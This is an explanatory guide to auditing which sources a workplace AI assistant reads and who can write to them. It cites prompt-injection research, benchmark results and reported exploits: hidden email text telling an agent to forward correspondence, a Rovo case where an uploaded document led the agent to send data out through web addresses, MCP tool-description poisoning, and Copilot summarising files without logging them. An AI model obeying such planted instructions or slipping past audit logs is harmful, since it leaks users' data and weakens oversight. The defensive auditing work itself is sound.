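# Auditing an AI Assistant's Retrieval Sources for Content Written by People Other Than the User

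## Why it matters who wrote what an assistant reads

A workplace AI assistant uses a large language model to answer questions and carry out tasks using an organisation's emails, files, support tickets, wiki pages and chat channels. Employees use it to find a contract term, summarise a week of correspondence or draft a reply to a customer. Much of the text it draws on comes from someone other than the person asking. An audit of retrieval sources lists everything the assistant can read and identifies who can add text to each item.

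The requester is the person who asked the assistant a question or gave it a task. A contributor is any person or program whose text is in a place the assistant reads. A contributor may be a colleague, a customer, a stranger who once sent an email, or a monitoring system that opens tickets automatically.

### How stored text reaches the model

A language model by itself has no access to a company's files, so the application around it supplies passages from them with each question. Suppose a sales manager asks which delivery date the company promised to a customer. The application searches the manager's mailbox and the shared drive, picks out passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the model's context along with the question. The context is all the text the model works from when it produces an answer. If the manager also wanted a confirmation sent, the model might then call a tool that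 sends an email.

Some applications prepare documents for search in advance. Software splits the documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Other applications let the model run a search or open a file while it works, then search again if the result falls short. Each of these requests is called a tool call. With either method, the user often sees the finished answer but little of the text that went into it.

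A connector is software that links an assistant to an outside service, such as a drive, mailbox or ticket system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to tools and data. A connector usually works with the requester's permissions, so it returns what that person could have opened themselves.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, write the assembly step as a formula:

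P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

The application prepares the requester's instruction and uses a template to combine it with the fetched content into one prompt, which the model processes as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Inside the model, a calculation called attention sets how strongly one token affects the processing of another. For tokens i and j, the raw score is hᵢ·hⱼ/√d, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the lists of numbers that represent the two tokens and d is the length of those lists. Zhang and colleagues point out that no term in this score records where either token came from. A template can put markers around fetched text, and training can teach a model to take account of them. But a contributor can write text that imitates a genuine instruction, and the model has to tell the two apart by their wording.

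### Planted instructions and planted facts

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of what they called indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions in content that an assistant will read, and the assistant acts on them as if the user had given them. Early work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but in this attack they need no access to the victim's assistant if they can write somewhere it will read. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. Bing's chat could read whatever page the user had open in the browser, and instructions on the page changed the model's behaviour even when the user could not see them.

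Some of these attacks are placed in a web page or document and reach the assistant only when a search retrieves them. Others arrive without a search, as email does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward recent internal correspondence to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent forwards the messages if the attack works. The sender doesn't have to pick a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

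A contributor can also change an answer without giving any instruction. If someone edits a wiki page to give the refund limit as £5,000 when it is really £500, an assistant that looks up the limit will probably report £5,000. This can happen even when nobody means any harm. Greshake and colleagues point to search chatbots that made factual mistakes, and even cited each other's misinformation, with no attacker involved. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists misinformation alongside injection among the risks of retrieval stores, and includes stale documents among the weaknesses that lead to those risks.

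A wrong claim is more misleading when an assistant repeats it without saying who wrote it. A manager who opens a customer's summary of a meeting knows whose version it is, but may not realize this when the assistant makes the same claim in its even, confident prose.

### The argument for an audit

The argument is short enough to set out in full:

1. Any text in the model's context can influence what the model writes or does.
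2. The assistant brings into that context material that the requester may read.
3. People other than the requester wrote some of that material.
4. So people other than the requester can influence the result.

An assistant that respects read permissions will not show the manager a file that the manager could not open. However, those permissions don't establish who wrote the file's contents. For example, one person reads a mailbox, but anyone who has the address can write to it.

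Some of the material an assistant reads was written by people other than the user. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define an "external-content adversary" as someone who controls content that an application may later retrieve or summarise, such as PDFs, emails and tickets. Zhang and colleagues assume much the same attacker and add knowledge-base entries to the examples. Someone could fit either description by sending a support request, without stealing a password or working at the company.

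If a company does not know who writes to its assistant's sources, it does not know who can affect the assistant's answers and actions. This does not mean that anyone has tampered with anything, and most of the influence is welcome, since an assistant that ignored what colleagues wrote would be useless.

### How well current models resist

The disputed claim is that any text in the context can influence the model. Developers now train models to treat instructions in fetched content as material to report on, and the results have improved quickly. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a test of 129 browser scenarios. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* put the model's resistance to indirect injection at 99.79% per query, up from 96.23%. OpenAI has also retired an older injection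 test, "Connectors", because recent models had saturated it.

The most useful comparison across companies comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in which people try to hijack AI agents. It builds a benchmark from the attacks that transfer best between models. The scenarios involve serious harm, such as leaking private data or making unintended payments. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. The GPT figures come from OpenAI and the rest from Anthropic. The two companies used nearly identical sets of about 1,800 attacks.

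| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Attacks succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the other companies' models that Anthropic compared, so the choice of model matters a lot. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in computer use, where the model operates a screen. In tool use, which is closest to what an office assistant does with its connectors, the success rate after 15 attempts was 0.0%. Given these results, someone could reasonably argue that a company should buy the best model and skip the audit.

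One difficulty with that advice is the volume of queries. OpenAI's 99.79% leaves a failure rate of 0.21% for each query that meets an attack, and the chance of at least one failure in n such queries is 1 − 0.9979ⁿ. If a company's 2,000 employees each ask the assistant 20 questions a day, and one question in 10,000 retrieves a planted instruction, the assistant will meet four attacks a day. The chance that at least one has succeeded reaches 50% after about 330 attacks, or a little over 80 working days. At the earlier rate of 96.23%, it would have reached 50% after about 18 attacks, within the first week.

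An audit is relevant to the one in 10,000 figure, which is invented. The real rate could be close to zero where only a few colleagues can write to the sources, and far higher where a public web form feeds them. Training lowers the chance that an attack works once the model reads it, but the number of attacks the model reads depends on who can write to the sources.

The calculation also treats encounters as independent, which they are not. Opus 5 failed on 0.4% of single attempts in Gray Swan's test. If every attempt had that same chance of succeeding, about 5.8% of attackers would succeed within 15 tries, but the measured figure was 4.8%. The gap suggests that some combinations of task and attack work fairly often, while most hardly ever do. A sender who finds one that works can use it again.

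Scores also depend on how a test is designed. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's test as 2.0% after 15 attempts. Anthropic later reported the 4.8% in the table, after adding 670 attacks and nine scenarios and changing some of the test conditions. OpenAI's 99.79% has a different weakness, because the company uses the same automated attack system, GPT-Red, to train and test its models.

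Attackers who adapt succeed much more often. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, refines its attempts against the model, and its newest version gets 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of the attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 38 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, the rate dropped to 12.80%, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 scenarios.

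Those figures need some discounting. Shade trained on the test scenarios, an advantage that an outsider writing to an unknown company's assistant would lack, and Anthropic calls the set-up highly permissive. Coding also differs from office work, and Anthropic's adaptive tests did not include tool use. Every successful attack came after a safety filter had passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and resisted the attack in all of them. But about 64% of the requests went to the older model, so a company that had bought the product for the new model's resistance would have got the older model's most of the time.

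PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor is a security company with a commercial interest in that finding, so the benchmark is better evidence that such attacks can work than of how often they would succeed.

These findings will become outdated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced the successor to Fable 5.1. The rates may well keep falling, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI has conceded that the problem may never be fully solved.

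Even a complete solution to planted instructions would not correct the false refund limit. Zhang and colleagues, who propose building labels of origin into the model itself, aim to stop outside text from acting as an instruction while still allowing it to affect the output in other ways. An assistant that reads documents needs that allowance because it cannot use a document without being affected by its content. So the first premise now holds only weakly for planted instructions, which rarely work and depend on the model and the attacker. For planted facts, the premise holds about as firmly as it did in 2023, and no injection benchmark measures their effect.

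### Two questions and a table

The audit covers which sources the assistant can read and who can write to them. The list of sources has to come first, because nobody can check who can write to a source that isn't on it. A source here is any store or channel whose content can reach the model during a requester's session. The people who can write to a source include everyone with the ability to do so, even if they have never used it.

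The answers go into a source register, a table with one row for each source. Each row gives the source's writer class and the evidence for it. The class is a grade for the widest group able to write there: requester only, named colleagues, whole organisation, named outsiders, or anyone. For the sales manager's assistant, a few rows might look like this:

| Source | Writer class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
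| Private notes file | Requester only | Sharing settings show a single account |
| Sales wiki | Whole organisation | Permissions page lets every employee edit |
| Folder shared with a customer | Named outsiders | Sharing list includes two of the customer's staff |
| Mailbox | Anyone | Test message from an unrelated outside account arrived |

The widest group determines the grade, so two outsiders are enough to set the grade of a folder that forty employees also use. The evidence column lets a second person repeat the check and lets later readers see whether somebody looked up a setting or assumed it.

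The register shows the manager that the customer, or someone posing as the customer, could have written the sentence the answer relies on. A row does not measure how dangerous a source is. Anyone can write to the mailbox, but this matters much more if the assistant can also read private files and send messages outside the company. A wide writer class also doesn't mean that the manager should disconnect the source. If the delivery date was promised by email, an assistant that couldn't read the mailbox would have no way to find it.

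## What counts as a source, and how to list them all

The register has one row per source, so the auditor first needs a rule for what gets a row. A store counts as a source if its content can reach the model. If the assistant has a tool and a permission that together let it read the HR drive, the HR drive is a source, even if nobody has asked about HR yet. It also doesn't matter whether the requester attaches a file, a search retrieves a passage, or the application silently adds a saved note, because the text ends up in the context each time.

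A store that no tool can read stays off the list, however sensitive it is. If the assistant can't query the company's payroll database, for example, nobody can use the database to put text in front of the model. If somebody exports the payroll to a spreadsheet on a shared drive that the assistant can read, the spreadsheet goes on the list.

### Connectors, containers and items

In the sales manager's company, the link to the shared drive is a connector, a folder on the drive is a container, and a contract in the folder is an item. Other services divide up in much the same way:

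| Connector | Container | Item |
|---|---|---|
| Shared drive | Folder | File |
| Mail service | Mailbox | Message |
| Chat service | Channel | Post |
| Ticket system | Project or queue | Ticket |
| MCP server | Tool | One result |

An auditor needs all three levels because admin consoles usually switch whole connectors on or off, people usually share folders or channels, and logs usually record single items. An auditor who mixes up the levels may be unable to compare a settings page that shows one connected drive with a log that shows 3,000 file names.

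The register works best with one row for each group of items that the same people can write to. Suppose the drive has a private folder, a folder for the sales team and a folder shared with a customer. A single row for the drive would take the grade of the most widely shared folder, "named outsiders", and the manager would learn nothing about the other two. Giving each of 40,000 files its own row would be accurate, but the register would be too long to read. So the auditor starts with one row for the connector and splits it only where different people can write. A file with its own sharing link gets its own row.

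The company can't always set the assistant's access separately for sources that have different writers. Markoulatos and Heilmann (2025) discussed this on a user forum for Rovo, the assistant built into Atlassian's ticket and wiki products. Administrators can choose which parts of SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, to show to an agent, but Heilmann could not confine an agent to the websites the company had connected. Atlassian's *Custom websites*, the product page for that website connector, lists text files and web pages as the types of item it indexes. Where a vendor publishes such a list, the auditor can copy it into the working notes.

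### Text that is easy to overlook

Attachments count as separate items, because the sender of an email may be passing on a report that someone else wrote. File names, calendar titles and display names count too. A drive search may return twenty file names before the assistant opens a single file, and whoever named those files wrote part of the context. These short fields don't need separate rows, but the auditor should note any that more people can write to than the rest of the source. For instance, only the manager may be able to edit the manager's diary, but anyone who sends an invitation chooses its title. Words in images, such as screenshots and scanned invoices, belong in the audit whenever the model can view images or the application converts them to text.

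A web page that the assistant opens from a link is a separate source from the email that contained the link. A trusted colleague may have sent the link, but the site's owner wrote the page and can change it afterwards. Nobody can list every page on the web, so a single row, "web pages the assistant can open", covers them all, with the class "anyone".

Even the box where the requester types can contain text written by someone else. Varonis, a security company, found that a link could load a full prompt into Atlassian's Rovo when a signed-in user clicked it. The Hacker News reported that Atlassian fixed this on 8 July 2026. If a product lets links or shared templates fill in the prompt, those links and templates count as sources.

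Past chats and stored memory also count as sources, because both can bring back content from earlier sessions. If the assistant summarised a customer's email in March and can search its old conversations in June, the customer's claims can reappear without anyone opening the mailbox. With stored memory, the application saves a short note about the user or the task and adds it to later sessions. The note may draw on anything that was in the context when the model wrote it. Both should have rows in the list, and their writers include everyone who could write to the sources behind them.

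A search index stores a copy of its sources, and it can keep that copy after the original has been changed or removed. If someone corrects the false refund limit on the wiki, the assistant may still retrieve the old figure until the software refreshes its index. An index may also keep passages from a drive that the company disconnected months ago. An index that can hold outdated text like this needs its own row, with the date of its last refresh.

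Tool descriptions are perhaps the least obvious source, because they look like part of the software. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, explains that each tool on an MCP server comes with a plain-language description, which the model reads to decide whether to use the tool. The server's developer writes this description. In Snyk's *How to Detect Tool Poisoning in MCP Server Security* (2025), a demonstration server for looking up software packages has a tool whose description contains planted instructions. The application puts the description into the context before the user's question, so the model reads the instructions even if it never calls the tool. MCP servers can also supply ready-made prompts, which go into the context word for word. One server may therefore need two rows, one for text its developer wrote and one for text its tools fetch.

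### Listing sources from the settings

No single list covers every source. Padilla searched eleven directories and databases for MCP servers on the public internet, and none of them covered the servers adequately. An auditor inside a company has the same problem on a smaller scale, and can make four lists, one each from settings, credentials, code and logs, and compare them.

The easiest place to start is the admin console, where the auditor writes down every connector, whether it is on, and which employees can use it. The auditor then checks the vendor's documentation for sources that have no switch. Atlassian, for example, lists four kinds of material for Rovo's chat: its own products, connected products from other companies, uploaded files and, with web search, the internet.

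For an MCP server, the auditor can send a standard tools/list request, which returns the name, description and expected inputs of each tool. Resources (data that the server offers at fixed addresses) and ready-made prompts have their own listing requests. The auditor also has to find the servers, because employees can add them to applications on their own computers, where the company's console won't show them. Snyk offers a free scanner, MCP-Scan, that looks for servers in the configuration files of applications such as Claude Desktop and Cursor.

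An auditor who relies on settings can miss a source that is still available or list a tool that doesn't work. Atlassian's *Manage Rovo access for Enterprise* describes how an administrator on the Enterprise plan can block Rovo for a single product. But as The Hacker News points out, a site may run several products from the Jira family, Atlassian's ticket systems. If one is blocked, Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as another still has Rovo enabled. According to an older Atlassian guide, connectors to other companies' products also stayed accessible with the main AI switch off. Conversely, a tool can appear in the listing but reject every request. Morales (2026), answering a user whose search tool kept returning an error, explained that administrators can now allow or block reading, writing and searching separately on Atlassian's MCP server.

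### What Rovo's web search switch left in place

Atlassian's announcement *Bring the power of the Web to your Rovo Agents* described web search as the feature that lets agents fetch live information from the internet. In August 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reported that switching this feature off did not stop Rovo from accessing the web.

In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a document with hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searched the tickets and the company's wiki, added what it found to a web address and opened the address. Whoever owned that site could read the material in the server's logs. When the user came back to the chat, it showed only the suggested ticket changes. The attack still worked after PromptArmor switched off web search for the whole organisation, because that setting did not remove the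 separate tool for opening web addresses.

PromptArmor demonstrated that data could be sent out, but an auditor listing sources needs to know what text can come in. A tool for opening search results is meant to return the text of web pages, so an auditor who saw "web search: off" and left the web out of the register would probably have been wrong. PromptArmor did not report testing whether web text could come in this way.

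The evidence comes from one company, PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, and The Hacker News did not treat the result as independently reproduced. PromptArmor says it told Atlassian on 23 May, received a case number two days later and followed up twice before publishing on 5 August. By 8 August, The Hacker News had found no update to the report and could not confirm a fix. It is unclear whether the July repair of the link flaw affected this route, or whether Atlassian has closed it since then.

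Atlassian's instructions for administrators, *Manage web access for Rovo*, help explain the result. They describe two switches. "Web access" controls whether Rovo can open public web pages, and "Web search" controls whether it can search for them. An administrator who turns off only web search leaves page access on, which fits what PromptArmor saw. The instructions are undated, so Atlassian may have written them before or after PromptArmor's report. PromptArmor mentions only the search switch, and neither its report nor The Hacker News gives a result with web access off. Atlassian warns that even with web access off, "a connected tool may not be blocked."

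A setting's name is therefore weak evidence of what the assistant can reach. The auditor should find out which tools remain after someone changes the setting, and then try them. Testing web access takes a few minutes. The auditor can put a harmless page on a server that the company controls, ask the assistant to open it, and check the server's log for a request. If a request arrives, the web is a source. Otherwise, that attempt failed, but another tool might still reach the web. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, Rovo also has a built-in research agent that can browse arbitrary websites over several steps.

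### Listing sources from the credentials

When someone connects a service to an assistant, the service usually issues a credential with a list of permissions, called scopes. One credential might let the assistant read mail, calendars and every file the user can open. The auditor collects the scopes from each service's admin pages, which may show more than the assistant's console does. Suppose the sales manager once approved a connector labelled "Mail", and the approval also covered the calendar. The scopes show that the assistant has access to the calendar, and strangers can send the manager invitations.

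Service accounts need a separate search. A service account belongs to a program, and an assistant that signs in with one can read whatever the account can, possibly including folders the requester cannot open. The auditor should check the account's group memberships as well as its scopes, because someone may have added it to a team years ago to make an export work.

Some products help connect credentials with activity. In June 2026, Atlassian began letting administrators search its audit logs by the type of sign-in and by the user on whose behalf a program acted (Atlassian, 2026). An auditor could use this to find programs missing from the list. Atlassian also has a switch that stops tools from signing in to its MCP server with API tokens, which are keys that programs use in place of a password. Atlassian notes that the switch blocks only this kind of sign-in, so a tool that signs in another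 way may still have access.

Scopes often overstate what the assistant reads, since a credential may permit access that no tool uses. They also omit every source that needs no credential, including public web pages, uploaded files, tool descriptions and, usually, stored memory.

### Listing sources from the code

For each tool, the auditor finds the code that runs when the model calls it, then traces the returned text to where it came from. A tool may have more sources than its name suggests. One called "get ticket", for example, might return the description, every comment, the customer's display name and the text of a linked page.

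Hou, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Unsafe by Flow*, automated this kind of tracing for MCP servers. Their program, MCP-BiFlow, reads a server's source code without running it. It must first find the code behind each tool, which is difficult because developers declare tools in many ways. In a sample of 100 Python servers, 54 used a simple label above the function. Among 100 JavaScript and TypeScript servers, the most common arrangement was a general handler that passes each call to the right code, which 44 of them used. MCP-BiFlow recognises 10 ways of announcing a tool and 16 ways of routing a call. It matches the two to identify the function that implements each tool and the branch of code that leads to it.

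Next, MCP-BiFlow marks values that come from outside the server, including web responses, file contents, output from other programs, a code project's change history and the logs of running software. The list is useful to human auditors too, since few people think of a log as something a stranger can write to. Hou and colleagues cite a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, where text in a program's log could influence the model's next tool call. When the code alone doesn't show whether a value came from outside, MCP-BiFlow uses a language model to classify it.

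The program then follows the marks. If the code copies a marked value, stores it in a larger object or passes it to another function, the mark goes with it. MCP-BiFlow also works backwards from each result to everything that contributed to it. In simplified notation:

paths = Forward(S) ∩ Backward(K)

Here S is the set of values from outside and K is the set of places where a tool returns its result. Forward(S) contains everything that outside values can flow into, and Backward(K) contains everything that can flow into a result. Code in both sets may lie on a path from an outsider's text to the model, so MCP-BiFlow checks whether the path is complete. In the paper's main example, a tool downloads a web page, shortens the text and returns it. The text stays marked from the download to the result, so MCP-BiFlow reports the path.

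MCP-BiFlow makes the same calculation for another kind of danger, in which something the requester supplies reaches a sensitive operation such as a system command. Hou and colleagues tested the program on 32 known flaws in MCP servers. It found 30, while four other analysis tools found between 1 and 11 each. All 32 flaws involve the requester's input, and the researchers mark only eight as also involving content that a server returned. The score is therefore strong evidence that MCP-BiFlow finds known security flaws, but weaker evidence of how completely it would list outside text. The test also can't show how many false alarms to expect, because every case was a real flaw.

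Hou and colleagues then ran MCP-BiFlow on 15,452 public code repositories. It flagged 549 groups of suspicious paths, and manual review confirmed 118 paths in 87 servers. Of these paths, 111 lead to running code, five lead to database queries, and two let an attacker choose an address for the server to contact. One server, a text editor, inserted a file path from the request into a system command. Another fetched public reports about software flaws and ran part of them as code. That case did involve outside content, but the confirmed flaw was in running it. The total of 87 doesn't measure how many servers let outsiders' text reach the model, because it leaves out servers that simply return text other people wrote. There must be far more of those, since a server that fetches web pages does this by design.

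In one of the paper's side experiments, the researchers switched off the step that finds the code behind each tool and repeated the analysis on findings they had already reviewed. The number of confirmed findings fell from 424 to 287. An auditor working by hand who searches only for the most common way of declaring a tool would probably miss many tools too.

An auditor can't get the whole list from code either. MCP-BiFlow may miss tools that a server creates while running, and it does not check tool descriptions for planted instructions. Customers also can't read the code of a hosted product such as Rovo or Copilot, but the auditor can call each of its tools from a test account and keep the raw result, if the product shows it.

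### Listing sources from the logs

Logs record what the assistant fetched in real use, so they can reveal sources that nobody thought to look for. According to Microsoft, the record of each conversation with its Copilot assistants lists the files, emails and other resources that Copilot accessed, with each item's identifier, type and name, and whether Copilot read or changed it. The record also marks any resource in which Microsoft's software detected an injection attack, and it names the plug-ins that Copilot used. If the plug-ins include "BingWebSearch", Copilot drew on the public web.

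To turn these records into a list of sources, the auditor has to group the items by container (site, folder or mailbox). Microsoft advises administrators to export the records to a spreadsheet file if they want to filter by accessed resource, and the auditor can then group the items there. A month of records might reduce to 60 containers, and any that don't appear on the other lists need an explanation.

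A company may have to set up logging in advance. Microsoft keeps audit records for its own assistants under the standard service. It charges separately for records of other companies' AI applications, which it keeps for 180 days, and administrators must turn on pay-as-you-go billing first to get them. In November 2025, Atlassian (2025) introduced a setting that lets administrators exclude third-party apps' activity from the audit log. An auditor who finds no third-party activity in that log should check the setting before concluding that no outside app has read anything.

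Even a log that is switched on can be incomplete. In July 2025 a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any record of having opened it. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause this deliberately by asking Copilot not to link to the file, but that it also happened by chance. Microsoft completed a fix in August and told Pistachio that it did not plan to notify customers. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) independently repeated the request after the fix and found the file in the record. That single test is reasonable evidence that the simple version of the problem had gone, but records from before the fix may still be missing files.

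The same check also turned up other places to look. Microsoft stores a second set of records in users' mailboxes for legal purposes, and these contained both the list of files and the conversation itself. Administrators can also retrieve conversations through a programming interface. If two of these records disagree about which files Copilot opened, at least one of them is incomplete.

Changes to an assistant can go unrecorded too. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's product for building custom agents was not logging, although Microsoft had documented them as logged events. They included publishing a new version of an agent and removing the requirement to sign in. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in later tests two of them again appeared in the log only occasionally or not at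 all. In March 2026 Microsoft said that its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Any auditor can repeat Datadog's test by creating a test agent, making each change that should leave a record, waiting 24 hours and searching the log.

Even a perfect log covers only what the assistant has already retrieved. If the assistant can read the HR drive but nobody has asked about HR, the drive won't appear in the log.

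### Reconciling the four lists

The auditor now puts every possible source into one table and marks which lists include it. For the sales manager's assistant, part of it might look like this:

| Possible source | Settings | Credentials | Code | Logs | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales wiki | Listed | Granted | Returned by a tool | Fetched | Add to the register |
| Calendar | Not listed | Granted | Returned by a tool | Nothing yet | Add to the register |
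| Web pages | Search switched off | None needed | Returned by a tool | Nothing yet | Test with a page the company controls |
| Old project drive | Not listed | Expired | No tool found | Fetched last month | Look for a leftover index |
| HR drive | Not listed | Granted | No tool found | Nothing yet | Withdraw the permission |

The auditor can learn from places where the records disagree. The old project drive has no working credential and no tool, yet the assistant fetched something from it last month. A leftover index or an MCP server on somebody's laptop would explain that. The drive stays on the list until the auditor knows which it was. The assistant has permission to read the HR drive, but no tool uses that permission. The HR drive isn't a source today, but a software update could make it one without any new approval.

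Where the lists conflict, a direct test often shows which is right. The auditor puts an unusual phrase in a document, waits for any index to refresh and asks the assistant about it from an ordinary employee's account. Markoulatos and Heilmann recommend much the same test for connected websites. If the assistant returns the phrase, it can read the source. If it doesn't, the search may have ranked the document too low, or the test account may lack access that another employee has. A failed test is therefore not enough reason to remove a source that a credential and a tool both support.

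Agreement between the four lists is reassuring only if they are independent. If an administrator fills in the credentials list by copying the connectors from the console, the second list adds no information. It helps to have different people prepare the lists. The overlap between independent lists can later help estimate how many sources all four missed.

The lists should also come from the same few days. Padilla confirmed 464 public MCP servers in one round of measurements, and 41.6% of them had disappeared by the next round, about 72 hours later. A company's approved connectors probably change much more slowly than servers on the open internet. But if the settings list dates from January and the logs from June, the auditor can't tell a missed source from one that somebody added between those dates.

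## Who can write to a source

After listing the sources, the auditor identifies the people and programs that can put text into each one. These form the source's writer set, written W(s) for a source s. The set includes people who don't use their edit rights, such as a colleague who received access to a folder two years ago and forgot about it. It also includes a program that opens tickets automatically and anyone whose words the program copies into them.

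For a requester r, the auditor flags the source s if its writer set contains anyone besides r:

flag s for r if W(s) \ {r} ≠ ∅

The left-hand side is the set of writers excluding the requester, and ∅ is the empty set. If any writers remain, someone else's text could reach the model during the requester's session.

### Why the result depends on the requester

Suppose the sales manager keeps a notes file that nobody else can edit. The file passes the test when the manager uses the assistant. If the manager then gives a deputy read-only access, the deputy's assistant can retrieve the notes too. The auditor has to flag the file for the deputy, because the manager wrote all of it.

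The audit flags a source with one writer for every requester except that writer. It flags a source with two or more writers for every requester, because at least one of the writers is always someone else. In a company with 2,000 employees, this saves a lot of work, because the auditor can test each shared source once and needs to go person by person only for single-writer sources, such as private notes and drafts.

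When a task runs with no user present, such as a summary that the assistant prepares every Monday, the requester is whoever set up the task.

### Writers, authors, owners and last editors

Suppose all 2,000 employees of a company can edit a wiki page about refunds. Six people wrote the current text, the head of support owns the page, and a support agent edited it last. The writer set is all 2,000 employees. The other facts are easier to find, because many products show an owner or last editor beside the title, but none of them can replace the writer set. The owner may have written none of the text, and the agent may have only fixed a comma.

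The six authors matter when somebody investigates a wrong answer and wants to know who typed the wrong figure. They are a poor guide to what the page will contain next month, because a seventh person may edit it by then. An auditor works before anyone asks the question, so the test has to count everyone who could write to the page. A flag therefore overstates the risk, since it means only that the 2,000 people could edit the refund page, and most of them never will.

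### What happens when an answer draws on several texts

An assistant rarely answers from a single document, so the auditor also needs a rule for combining sources. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) provides one. Information-flow control labels data and determines the label of anything derived from it. An integrity label records how trustworthy the data's origin is. The simplest scheme has two labels, trusted and untrusted, but a label can also be the full set of possible writers. The label for a combination of two texts is then the union of their sets.

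In their example, users A, B and C can write to text x, and users B, C and D can write to text y. The combined text xy gets the label

{A, B, C} ∪ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C, D}

because any of the four could have contributed to it. Permission to read works the other way round. If the same two sets listed the people allowed to read x and y, only B and C could read the combination, since they alone may see both halves. As an assistant adds documents to an answer, the group allowed to read the answer can only stay the same or shrink, while the group that may have influenced it can only stay the same or grow.

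The rule extends to an answer drawn from k retrieved items, d₁ to dₖ:

W(answer) = {r} ∪ W(d₁) ∪ W(d₂) ∪ … ∪ W(dₖ)

The requester belongs in the set because the question is part of the context. Suppose the sales manager's answer draws on the private notes, a team plan that 12 people including the manager can edit, and a contract that the same 12 people and two of the customer's employees can edit. The set has 14 members, so 13 people besides the manager could have shaped the answer. The customer's employees can edit only the contract, but they are in the set for the whole answer, including the sentences that came from the notes.

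The test for single sources fits this rule. Removing r from a union leaves somebody exactly when removing r from at least one of its parts leaves somebody. An auditor who has tested every source therefore knows which mixtures the test would flag.

Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so their labels leave out the developers who write them. A company that uses other people's MCP servers can't safely assume this and should add those developers to the union. The rule also counts the writers of passages that the model read but ignored. Costa and colleagues accept that this may be too cautious, and point to other researchers' work on identifying which messages influenced a response and regenerating it from those alone. The new response's label can then list fewer writers.

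The theory long predates language models. In 1976, Dorothy Denning showed how to arrange security labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a definite combination. In 1977, Kenneth Biba applied similar ideas to integrity, with rules to stop less trusted data from corrupting more trusted data. In one of his policies, a program's trust level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. An assistant's context should be treated the same way, because once it includes an email from a stranger, that stranger could have influenced everything the assistant writes afterwards.

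### Why checking read permission is not enough

Companies that introduce an assistant usually check that it won't show people files they shouldn't see. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, set out what a perfect version of that check would achieve. They label each item d with ℓ(d), the set of users allowed to read it. For a group of users U, the usable data is

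D_U = {x ∈ D : U ⊆ ℓ(x)}

which means every item in the collection D that all members of U may read. A system has the property they call non-interference if changes to anything outside D_U make no difference to the answers that U receives.

This offers some protection against other people's text. If the sales manager can't read the engineering wiki, nobody can influence the manager's answers by editing it. But the guarantee doesn't distinguish between files within D_U, whether the manager wrote them or a stranger sent them. Wutschitz and colleagues recognise this gap and suggest that someone about to send an email drafted by an assistant may want to check that its sources were trustworthy, even if the recipient is allowed to see all of them.

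The number of people who can read a source can differ greatly from the number who can write to it. Every employee may read the staff handbook, but perhaps only two people in HR can change it. A mailbox has one reader and countless possible writers. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats an arrangement like the mailbox's as the realistic starting point for an attack. Its attacker has "insert-only" access, which allows adding documents to a collection but not reading or deleting what is already there, so a list of the collection's readers would not include this person.

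An attacker may grant the read permission themselves by sharing a document with a colleague, whose assistant is then allowed to retrieve it. The assistant can read the attacker's text without violating any permission.

### The Slack AI case

This difference between reading and writing became a problem for Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service, in August 2024. Its assistant, Slack AI, answered questions by searching messages in the requester's private channels and in the workspace's public channels, including public channels the requester had never joined. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how one member could use this to obtain another member's private data.

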